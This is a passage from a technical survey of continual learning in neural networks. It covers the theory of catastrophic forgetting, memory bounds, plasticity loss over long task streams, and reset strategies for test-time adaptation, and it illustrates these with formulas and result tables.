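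Every new version also needs checking, especially when errors could do serious harm. Monolith's new weights affect recommendations as soon as they reach the live copy, but one slightly worse recommendation does little harm. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have tended to avoid automatic retraining. For a medical system, approval time could easily matter more than training time.

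Operators also need a way to reverse a bad update that gets through. OpenAI quickly reduced the problem with GPT-4o by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. Monolith saves a copy of its training weights every day in case a machine fails. Liu and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 machines and 15 million daily users, one failure would lose a day of feedback from about 15,000 people. Restoring a saved copy can recover what a model has forgotten, but it also discards whatever the model has learned since.

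Verwimp and colleagues point out that deleting old data to protect privacy may not be enough, because training examples can sometimes be recovered from a model's weights. They also give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling. Training on the user's device avoids sending private data to a company, but memory and computing power are scarce there.

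Factories can run into the storage limit too. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied Bosch data covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it is often infeasible, but the model still has to work on older configurations because they remain in use. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This setting is close to the one the standard task sequence represents.

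## What theory says about long streams

A factory with 25 product configurations has about as many tasks as a benchmark. But with thousands of tasks, each of the four families of methods has a different problem.

Suppose a replay method has room for 2,000 examples. It can store 20 per class for 100 classes, but with 10,000 classes, at least 8,000 have no stored example. A larger buffer can hold examples of every class, but training would still revisit each class rarely. If each update includes 64 replayed examples spread evenly over the 10,000 classes, each class appears about once every 156 updates.

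Weight penalties need no old data, but they add up. Take a single weight whose best value is $a$ for each of $n$ old tasks and $b$ for the new one. If all the tasks count equally and their losses are equally steep, the total loss is lowest at

$$w = \frac{na + b}{n+1}.$$

The weight therefore moves halfway to $b$ after one old task, but only 1% of the way after 99. This is a sensible compromise if all 100 tasks still matter, but if the right value has changed permanently, the model adapts more slowly the longer it runs.

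Distillation copies the old network's responses into the new one and repeats this at every task. If each copy kept 99% of the earlier skill, about 37% would remain after 100 tasks. Methods that give each task its own parameters avoid this loss, but the network keeps growing. If each task adds 1% of the original network's size, the network doubles after 100 tasks and is 101 times its original size after 10,000.

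Lesort therefore advises keeping the memory and computation for each update below a fixed limit, since the number of training sets may be unlimited. *Continual Learning for Robotics*, however, accepts growing methods because it assumes that practical applications involve a "finite (and reasonable)" number of tasks.

### Two tasks that share a solution

This arithmetic ignores how tasks interact. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies the interaction in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each task has too little data to determine all the weights, so many settings fit it perfectly. Gradient descent trains the model on each task until it reaches the nearest setting that fits, without replay or other protection against forgetting. The crucial assumption is that at least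 one setting fits all the tasks at once.

With two weights, the settings that fit a task can form a line. Let task A require $w_2 = 1$ and task B require $w_1 = w_2$. The lines cross at an angle of 45 degrees at (1, 1), which is the shared solution. Starting from (0, 0), training alternates between the tasks:

| Task just fitted | Weights | Distance from the shared solution |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 |
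| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| A | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |

Learning B for the first time damages A, because $w_2$ falls from 1 to 0.5. But each switch also multiplies the distance from the shared solution by cos 45°, or 0.707, so after ten switches only about 3% of it is left. For two tasks at a general angle $\theta$, with weights $w_k$ after $k$ fits and a shared solution $w^\star$, the bound is

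$$\lVert w_k - w^\star \rVert^2 \le (\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\, \lVert w^\star \rVert^2 .$$

The number of repetitions also determines which pairs of tasks cause the most forgetting. After the model has trained on each task once, forgetting is worst when the tasks are 45 degrees apart. Nearly identical tasks interfere little with each other, and perpendicular tasks don't interfere at all. But each switch between nearly identical tasks brings the model only slightly closer to the shared solution, so the little forgetting they cause persists. By the hundredth fit, forgetting is worst at about 6 degrees. Experiments with one pass and with fifty could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether similar tasks are a problem.

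### Adversarial, repeated and random orders

The table below gives the bounds for longer sequences. $k$ is the number of fits, $T$ the number of different tasks and $d$ the number of weights. A task's rank is the number of independent constraints it places on the weights; $r$ is the average rank and $r_{\max}$ the largest. Forgetting is the final model's average squared error on the tasks it has seen, with the data and the shared solution scaled to have size at most 1. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 2025 results and uses half the squared error.

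| Order | Worst-case forgetting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each task once, in the worst possible order | Within order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the maximum, 1 | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, after more than $T$ cycles | At least $\frac{T^2}{24ek}$, at most the smaller of $\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{k}}$ and $\frac{T^2(d-r_{\max})}{2k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random, with repeats | On average at most $\frac{9(d-r)}{k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
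| Random, with repeats | On average of the order of the smallest of $\frac{1}{\sqrt[4]{k}}$, $\frac{\sqrt{d-r}}{k}$ and $\frac{\sqrt{Tr}}{k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, no repeats | On average at most the smaller of $\frac{7}{\sqrt[4]{k-1}}$ and $\frac{d-r+1}{k-1}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |

In the worst-case order, a model can forget almost everything, even though one setting of the weights would fit every task. Suppose the weights that fit each task form a line through this shared solution, and each line is turned one degree from the last. Training on each new task multiplies the weights' distance from the shared solution by cos 1°, which is nearly 1. After 90 steps the weights have moved a quarter of the way around the shared solution and are still 98.6% as far from it as at the start. They now fit the last task perfectly and the first one about as badly as possible.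 The model forgets the tasks in between less, so Evron and colleagues place most tasks close to the first one and nearly perpendicular to the last.

In a fixed cycle, forgetting eventually disappears, but the guarantee can be very weak. With ten tasks, the bound $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ doesn't fall below 1 until the model has completed 1,000 cycles. A random order led to less forgetting in a simulation of 128 tasks chosen to be hard for the cyclic order. The 2022 bound for random orders doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but it does depend on the number of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it is uninformative until the model has gone through billions of fits.

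The 2025 paper removed this dependence. It also separated the effect of randomness from that of repetition by showing that forgetting tends to zero as a random sequence gets longer, even if no task ever returns. Because of the halving, forgetting in that paper cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound of $7/\sqrt[4]{k-1}$ is uninformative until about 38,000 tasks, when it falls below 0.5. Forgetting may well fall much sooner in practice, because the bound covers even the hardest possible set of tasks.

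Other work has narrowed the gap. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved the rate, and *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, October 2025) cites a bound of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, with or without repeats. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) states that with random repeats no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than $1/k$. Cutting the bound on forgetting to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many fits at a rate of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, 100 times as many at $1/\sqrt{k}$ and ten times as many at $1/k$.

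The worst case relies on neighbouring tasks being similar, and one way to avoid this is to make each task as different as possible from the one before. Tsipory and colleagues found that this ordering reduced the average loss faster than a random order, both on random data and when training a linear classifier on CIFAR-100. But they also proved that it can fail catastrophically if each task appears only once. If tasks can repeat, the loss falls at a rate of at least $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$.

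Similar results hold for classification if a single linear boundary can separate the classes in every task. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) shows that when tasks repeat in random order, the bound shrinks exponentially with $k/T$, though slowly if the boundary passes close to the data. The paper argues that random orders are more realistic than cycles, because a driverless taxi drives familiar routes in random order.

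The standard benchmarks, including Permuted MNIST and many versions of Split CIFAR-100, mostly use random orders too. Evron and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that this may contaminate the results, because on a long enough sequence the random order itself reduces forgetting, whatever method is being tested. They point out that Lesort and colleagues saw forgetting decrease under plain training on such a benchmark, and that real tasks often change gradually rather than in random order.

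### What a perfect learner would need

The linear results describe plain training. Other researchers have asked what any method would require to guarantee that it forgets nothing important.

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) defines a set for each task, containing all the weight settings that meet some standard on that task, such as an error below 5%. After $t$ tasks, an optimal learner's weights must lie in all $t$ sets. Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The paper concludes that the problem is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (flat-sided shapes), so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

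Their example, a linear model whose predictions must all be within a fixed margin of the right answers, is not very convincing. Each data point imposes two linear inequalities on the weights, and standard linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all. A learner that had kept all its data could therefore solve the example, so the difficulty seems to lie less in the calculation than in what the learner has kept.

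Knoblauch and colleagues also show that an optimal learner needs "perfect memory", meaning that it can reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that earlier tasks haven't ruled out. It needs every group because later tasks might rule out all but one. This doesn't necessarily require storing every example, but it helps explain why replay tends to beat weight penalties, especially when there are very many tasks. A penalty keeps the model near one old solution, which works only if a good solution for the new task lies nearby.

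Both results make the unusually harsh assumption that tasks can be almost arbitrary, with no relationship between one and the next. In contrast, next month's news articles will be in much the same language as this month's, so a news model could safely discard many solutions that a perfect learner in this theory would have to keep.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, reach a strong conclusion about memory even when a single rule fits every task. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a measure of its flexibility, and let each data point take up $b$ bits. One rule then takes roughly $vb$ bits to write down. For some sets of rules, a learner that goes through $T$ tasks once, and must end with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on each, needs memory of order

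$$\frac{T v b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}.$$

This is about the size of an adequate training sample from every task, so in the worst case a learner can't do much better than storing those samples.

The proof uses a sequence in which each early task contains only positive examples from its own region. A learner could fit all of these tasks by labeling every point positive. The final task adds negative examples in one of the regions, and the learner then needs a record of exactly which points there were positive. Since this could happen in any region, the learner must have stored these details for all of them.

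Repeating the task sequence greatly reduces the memory needed. With $c$ passes over the whole sequence, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about $(T/\varepsilon)^{2/c} \cdot vb$ bits, ignoring some smaller factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error of 1%, the multiplier on $vb$ is 10 with ten passes and about 1.6 with fifty. Chen and colleagues note that robots and self-driving cars routinely revisit similar environments. But the theorem assumes that the same complete sequence repeats, which is much more orderly than a few familiar situations returning.

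*Continual learning: a feature extraction formalization* (Peng and Risteski, 2022) makes different assumptions. The model has a fixed number of features that all tasks share, plus a small linear classifier for each task, and it knows which task each input comes from. After a task ends, the model can still adjust the shared features but not that task's classifier. If the features are linear functions of the input and the data meet some further conditions, Peng and Risteski's algorithm provably keeps the error low on every task. It does this by changing the features only in directions that earlier tasks don't use.

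If the features are non-linear, no such guarantee is possible in general. Peng and Risteski construct tasks for which suitable shared features exist, but no learner restricted to the given type of features can guarantee an error below 1/1000 on all of them with a probability of at least one half, even with unlimited computing power. The learner may commit to a classifier for an early task that is incompatible with the features it later needs. This can happen with only two tasks, so the obstacle is the frozen classifier, not the length of the stream. A system that kept some old data could refit the classifier.

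### Where real streams depart from the theory

The linear rates, Chen and colleagues' bounds and Peng and Risteski's results all assume that one solution fits every task. This is plausible for digits, whose labels never change, and for very large models, which can fit almost any consistent data. The assumption fails under class drift, where the correct answer to the same question changes. In the two-weight example, contradictory tasks would be parallel lines, and the weights would jump back and forth between them forever. A model that still gave the old answer after the change would be wrong. Evron and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the assumption excludes cases in which forgetting is beneficial.

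Adding dates can sometimes restore a shared solution. "Who is the prime minister?" has contradictory answers in 2016 and 2018, and specifying the year, as in "Who was the prime minister in 2016?", removes the contradiction. Whether a stream has a shared solution therefore depends partly on the information the model receives with each item.

The theory also takes the division into tasks for granted, as Korte and colleagues point out about the results of Knoblauch and colleagues and of Peng and Risteski. The same applies to the linear rates, in which $k$ counts fits and not examples or days. For the assistant's year of messages described earlier, a bound of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ would be about half as large with weekly tasks as with monthly ones, although the stream is identical. (The two divisions would also produce different models, because each model trains to convergence on different blocks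 of data.)

### The big-world argument

Javed and Sutton reject the idea of a shared solution. Their "big world hypothesis", set out in a 2024 paper, is that in many decision problems the learner is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to Amii's summary of a talk by Javed, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such a learner could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data, so it has to approximate. The best approximation for its current situations may differ from the best one for next year's, so the learner should keep adjusting, which Sutton and colleagues called "tracking" in 2007. Javed concludes that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are promising, since computing power is also limited.

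The argument also assumes that the near future resembles the recent past. For example, a learner might be able to store only one number and have to predict a value that is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1 at every step. A learner that repeats the last value is wrong once every 100 steps, for an average squared error of 0.04. But if the value were picked at random at every step, repeating the last one would give an average squared error of 2, and the fixed prediction would be better.

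One objection is that a bigger learner could solve the problem without tracking. In the example, a model with enough capacity to recognise the current phase from other inputs would need only one fixed rule. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks converge on similar representations of the world as they grow. But it also notes that more computing power leads to more complex AI agents, which are part of the world a learner has to model.

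The outcome depends partly on whether the learner's resources or the world's complexity grows faster. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves a version of this for a simplified decision-maker. If its resources grow faster than the complexity of the world, its losses eventually vanish. If they don't, it ends up ignoring almost all possible states of the world, even though its resources keep growing. As a practical criterion, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) suggests counting an environment as big if increasing the learner's capacity never brings diminishing returns.

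Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that no amount of scale is enough, because a learner is always part of its world. They model the world as an unbounded grid, like Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. A learner is a finite patch of cells, so the grid always contains more than the learner can represent. They prove that the learner's capacity limits its "interactivity", roughly how complex its behaviour can be while remaining predictable from its own experience, and they argue that a learner seeking interactivity must never stop learning. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of goal. Their experiments measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with a copy that has stopped learning. A company that wants accurate answers to a stable set of questions has a different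 goal, and a fixed model might meet it.

Another objection is that a model with fixed weights can look things up in a large archive instead of storing everything in its weights. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' bound, which counts everything the learner carries forward, including an archive. But storage is often cheap, as it is for the assistant's 13 gigabytes of messages a year, so retrieval is a serious alternative to updating the weights, at least for facts that somebody has written down. The archive still needs new entries as the world changes, so the system keeps adapting even if its weights stay fixed.

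## Experiments that lengthen the stream

### Classes that keep returning

The linear theory predicts that forgetting shrinks when the same few tasks keep coming back. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this also happens in deep networks. They trained a network on pairs of MNIST digits, with one shared set of outputs and no protection against forgetting. In a single pass through the pairs, the network forgot each pair as it learned the next, as usual. But when they kept repeating the sequence, accuracy on all ten digits gradually rose.

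Real streams seldom repeat so exactly, so they also designed SCoLe (short for "Scaling Continual Learning"), which builds sequences of hundreds or thousands of tasks by random draws. For each task, it picks $C$ of a dataset's $N$ classes, and the network trains only on those. The test always covers all $N$ classes. A given class has a $C/N$ chance of being in any task, so

$$\text{expected gap between appearances of a class} = \frac{N}{C}\ \text{tasks}.$$

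When each task uses two classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each class returns about every 5 tasks. With two classes per task from CIFAR-100, each class returns about every 50 tasks, but a particular pair returns much less often, about once in 4,950 tasks.

On MNIST, the network's accuracy climbed over hundreds of tasks to about the level of ordinary shuffled training. The network seemed to accumulate nothing during the first few tasks, so an experimenter who stopped after five would have concluded that it could not accumulate knowledge. Lesort and colleagues saw accuracy build up on all six datasets they tried, using 500 tasks for the three simplest and 1,000 for the others.

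Most of these runs changed standard training in two small ways. The first was to remove momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and so mixes the previous task's gradient into the new task. The second was to mask the outputs of classes missing from the current batch, so that training on cats and dogs no longer lowered the output for "ship". Networks could also accumulate knowledge without these changes, but the result depended more on the learning rate.

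Lesort and colleagues then made some CIFAR-100 classes much more likely to appear than others. The table shows percent accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks. The last column, based on one of their reference points, is for a hypothetical network that classifies 80% of a class's images correctly during a task containing that class and forgets the class completely afterwards.

| How often a class appears | Standard network | Network 16 times as wide | Complete forgetting between tasks |
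|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% of tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | Below 0.1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4 | 32.0 | 0.8 to 8 |
| 10% to 100% | 41.4 | 45.9 | 8 to 80 |

The clearest evidence of retention is for classes that appear in 1% to 10% of tasks, where even the standard network does far better than it would if it had forgotten them completely. Results for the highest frequency range are harder to interpret because that range can include classes that appear in almost every task. The standard network shows no sign of retaining classes that appear in fewer than 1% of tasks. Recurrence therefore helps a network keep common material, but a real stream also contains many rare things that someone may still ask about.

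These results suggest a form of replay that needs less compute. Lesort and colleagues stored examples of every class but replayed only those that returned roughly every 10 to 100 tasks. This added 21% to the compute used by plain training, whereas replaying all earlier classes would have added 873%. The method was more accurate than random replay with the same compute, but the difference was only narrowly significant ($p = 0.04$). They didn't compare its accuracy with that of full replay.

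Returning tasks don't always produce steady gains. *NeuMoSync* (2026), which introduces a new method, describes a sequence in which every third task is the same one and no other task repeats. The existing methods didn't lose accuracy on the repeated task, but they gained little from each return. SCoLe never changes the correct label for an image, so its results don't cover streams in which old answers become wrong.

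### What brief retraining recovers

Knowledge can build up in SCoLe only if the network retains something between a class's appearances. To test this, Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then on a series of distractor tasks with other classes and scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the original five classes collapsed, even when that task returned every five tasks. They also measured accuracy after retraining a network for one pass through the original task's data. This accuracy fell only slowly over the distractor tasks, and it tended to rise if the original task kept returning. The network had therefore retained something useful about the original task, even though it could no longer perform it.

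*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* applies a similar test to standard sequences of 5 to 20 image tasks, with at most ten examples for retraining. Before retraining, plainly trained networks were often close to random guessing on old tasks. After retraining on five examples, their accuracy came close to that of networks that had replayed old data throughout training. The gain was much larger on old tasks than on tasks the network had never seen, so the network was recovering earlier learning as well as learning from the five examples.

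The same experiments revealed a drawback of elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method introduced earlier. The usual measure of plasticity, accuracy on a task straight after full training on it, was roughly the same for every method. For a finer measure, the researchers tested how well each network learned a future task from ten examples. Elastic weight consolidation did well on the five-task digit sequence, but its ability to learn from a few examples fell sharply on the 20-task sequences. One would expect this if the penalties from old tasks add up.

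The amount of lost performance that returns depends on which part of the network the experimenter retrains. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a network whose accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero. Training a new output layer on that task's data, with the rest of the network frozen, raised accuracy to 41.5%. Some of that recovery may be new learning, since a new output layer can often do fairly well using general visual features.

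Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, used a stricter comparison. They trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 text-classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer. After plain sequential training, this raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7%. Joint training on all the tasks reached 96.4%, so retraining the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap. For three methods that use replay or distillation, it closed 96% to 99% of the gap.

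The remaining quarter was unevenly distributed. For plain training, the final gap was close to zero on one set of tasks about relationships between people, places and organisations, and about 44 points on another. Damage inside the network can therefore be negligible or severe. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single moment can't show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

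The difference matters for a deployed system only if someone can supply the examples. Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer before testing each task, using that task's own data, which an operator couldn't do without knowing what users were about to ask. They also tried a more practical version, in which they retrained the output layer once on about one stored example per class, and this still raised accuracy by 23.8 points on average.

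### Thousands of new tasks

A network that forgets every earlier task can still be useful if it learns each new one well. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether the ability to learn new tasks lasts. They reported their results in a 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, and a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

Their main test was Continual ImageNet. Each task is to tell two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, such as cats and houses, with 600 training images and 100 test images per class. The experimenters train the network for 250 passes through the 1,200 training images and test it on the 200 test images. They then reset its output layer, keep its other weights and move on to another random pair. There are about half a million possible pairs, and because they are chosen at random, later tasks are no harder on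 average than earlier ones. Falling accuracy therefore means that the network is getting worse at learning. Forgetting doesn't affect the score, because the score covers only the current task.

In the preprint, the deep network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also scored about 77%, so the deep network had lost almost all the advantage of its depth.

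A short run would have been misleading. At some learning rates, accuracy rose over the first few tasks before it fell. The highest of the three learning rates shown gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy later dropped below that of the linear network, so someone tuning on two tasks would have picked a setting that eventually failed. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that with only a few tasks, plasticity loss "may not occur at all".

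They found the same problem in a setting closer to ordinary retraining. A larger network learned CIFAR-100 in stages, with five new classes added at each stage and all the old data kept. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes the advantage began to reverse, and with all 100 the larger network was 5% behind. The loss appeared within 20 stages, so it doesn't always take thousands of tasks to develop.

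### How units stop learning

In networks that had lost plasticity, Dohare and colleagues found that the weights had grown, many units were almost always inactive, and the remaining units had become more alike. These changes don't by themselves show what causes the loss.

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) offers an explanation for small networks. A typical hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, then outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ is negative for some image, a slight change to the unit's weights leaves its output at zero, so the unit learns nothing from that image. A unit is "dead" if this happens for every image.

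According to Nakatsuka and Kubo, switching tasks pushes units towards this state. While learning a task, the output layer comes to rely on the active units to make confident predictions. After a switch, many of those predictions are wrong, and training reduces the error partly by turning down the units behind them. In their simplified model with random labels, the average downward push on a unit is proportional to

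$$\kappa \sum_n K_n\, \varphi'(z_n)\, \varphi(z_n).$$

The sum runs over the images, and $\varphi(z_n)$ is the unit's output for image $n$. The slope $\varphi'(z_n)$ measures how strongly that output responds to a small change in $z_n$, and $\kappa$ measures how closely the output layer has fitted the old task. $K_n$ depends on the unit's inputs and is positive if they are never negative. For the unit described above, every term is then zero or positive, so the push can only be downward. Learning the next task raises $\kappa$ again, and the switch after it brings another push.

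To test whether the lost slopes matter, Nakatsuka and Kubo changed only the slopes used in training and left the network's current outputs unchanged. On Continual ImageNet, giving a worn network its earlier slopes raised its accuracy by 15.7 points while it learned the next task. Giving an early network the worn slopes lowered its accuracy by 21.2 points. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, but restoring the slopes recovered only about 55% of the lost accuracy.

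Counting dead units is a less reliable guide to plasticity loss. In one of Nakatsuka and Kubo's networks, 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead after 500 tasks, and accuracy during learning had fallen from 81.8% to 54.9%. With a learning rate ten times lower, nearly half the units in that layer were dead, but the network hadn't lost plasticity, though it learned slowly and averaged 75.0% over the whole sequence. They also found that their explanation didn't fully account for plasticity loss in networks with normalisation layers or in some small transformers, the type of network used for language models.

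### Keeping a network able to learn

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. For each unit it keeps a running measure of usefulness,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. At intervals, it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions at first. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, since they would otherwise always rank last. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

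This prevented the decline on both Continual ImageNet and CIFAR-100. L2 regularisation, a much older technique that shrinks all the weights towards zero, also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Some other common techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the decline worse.

Continual backpropagation could make forgetting worse in a stream where old material returns after a long gap. Its measure of a unit's usefulness mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, so a unit needed only for a skill that hasn't come up recently scores low. Experiments on Continual ImageNet can't detect this forgetting because they never retest old tasks.

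Later comparisons of continual backpropagation with other methods have been mixed. After tuning each method, Nakatsuka and Kubo found that continual backpropagation preserved plasticity less well than their own intervention on Continual ImageNet, but better on Permuted MNIST. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally did not improve on its base method in simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that the main difficulty was retention, in which case extra plasticity would have helped little.

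*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests whether large language models have the same problem. The researchers trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each turn lasted 5 billion tokens, and some models went through as many as 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

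All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while larger ones first improved as they learned more languages. For a model with $P$ parameters, they estimate that the decline begins after about

$$0.000013 \times P^{0.827}\ \text{turns}.$$

Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the time before the decline by about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested. The effects were also small. For instance, the 314-million-parameter model initially improved by a little over 1.5% on the measure used.

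Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without abrupt switches between languages, when trained on a constant mixture of all eight, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer to fall below its starting point. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

### Learning without correct answers

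All the experiments so far gave the network correct labels. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts to new conditions, such as fog on a camera lens, using only the unlabeled images it receives. The usual method makes the model more confident in its predictions by reducing their entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers.

A case with two classes shows the danger. Let $z$ be the model's score for class A minus its score for class B, and $p$ the probability it gives to A. If training could adjust $z$ directly with learning rate $\eta$, the two kinds of update would be

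$$\text{with a label: } \Delta z = \eta\,(y - p), \qquad \text{by reducing entropy: } \Delta z = \eta\, z\, p(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is A and 0 if it is B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60% and the answer is B. The label lowers $z$ and corrects the mistake. Reducing entropy raises $z$, because A is already ahead, so the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The same weights serve every image, so a mistake can spread until the model gives the same few answers to everything.

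The main long test used to be a sequence of 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, with 750,000 images in all. Press, Schneider and colleagues built a stream ten times as long in *RDumb* (2023), called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each of its 7.5 million images has two corruptions, one of which gradually fades as the other grows stronger. The researchers measured the difficulty of each combination in advance and chose a path along which an unadapted model's accuracy stayed roughly constant. A fall in an adapting model's accuracy therefore can't be due to the images getting harder.

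These are mean accuracies for the same basic network, in percent:

| Method | Shorter test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculated image statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

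Tent reduces the entropy of the model's predictions. ETA does the same but skips images on which the model is too uncertain or gives predictions too similar to its recent ones. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving far from the original weights. ETA looks slightly better than EATA on the shorter test, but on CCC-Medium ETA collapses, while EATA is twice as accurate as the unadapted model.

RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It had the highest accuracy on all four tests. Recalculating the image statistics for each batch, without carrying anything forward, also avoided collapse. Any method that learns from its own predictions over a long stream should at least beat these two simple alternatives.

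The stream's length may not fully explain ETA's collapse. If 1.1% is its average accuracy over the entire stream, ETA must have failed early, because 30% accuracy over the first tenth alone would have made the average at least 3%. That first tenth is as long as the entire older test, so the new mixtures of corruptions probably contributed.

The exact figure is also hard to reproduce. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran ETA on CCC-Medium in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. They got an average of 19.0%, slightly above the unadapted model, but results varied widely between runs. They confirmed the collapse on CCC-Hard.

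### When to reset

Lim and colleagues object that a fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well or leave a failing one in use. A full reset also discards everything the model has learned, and its accuracy drops until it adapts again.

Their alternative watches for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. For each batch of images, they average the model's scores and convert them into probabilities $\hat p_c$ for the classes $c$. The concentration is then

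$$\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c .$$

With 1,000 classes, the concentration ranges from about −6.9, when the probabilities are equal, to 0, when one class has all the probability. If it rises above its running average, the system restores the original weights of the layers nearest the output, and the further it rises, the more layers are restored. A separate penalty helps preserve weights that were important earlier.

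ROID, an adaptation method that already mixes some of the original weights back in, scored 12.5% on CCC-Hard alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with adaptive resets. When the corruptions changed at irregular intervals, fixed resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. But fixed resets still raised ETA's accuracy in the irregular test from 1.8% to 11.9%, so the objection to fixed resets applies mainly to methods that are already fairly stable.

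Keeping some knowledge helps most clearly when conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions twenty times. With fixed resets, ROID scored 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last, whereas with adaptive resets it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%. On four other kinds of images, the improvement was only 0.2 points.

### Why longer streams have such different effects

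In SCoLe, each time a class returns, the network trains on it again with correct labels and can relearn what it has forgotten. Classes also return in Continual ImageNet, but each task uses only two of 1,000 classes, so a class returns after 500 tasks on average. The Continual ImageNet score measures how well the network can still learn after millions of updates, not how well it remembers earlier classes.

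Repeating tasks frequently would not necessarily have prevented the loss of plasticity. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, every language returned after eight turns, and the models still became slower at learning a new one. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot under conditions that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. This stream was not fully stationary, though, because the robot's behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

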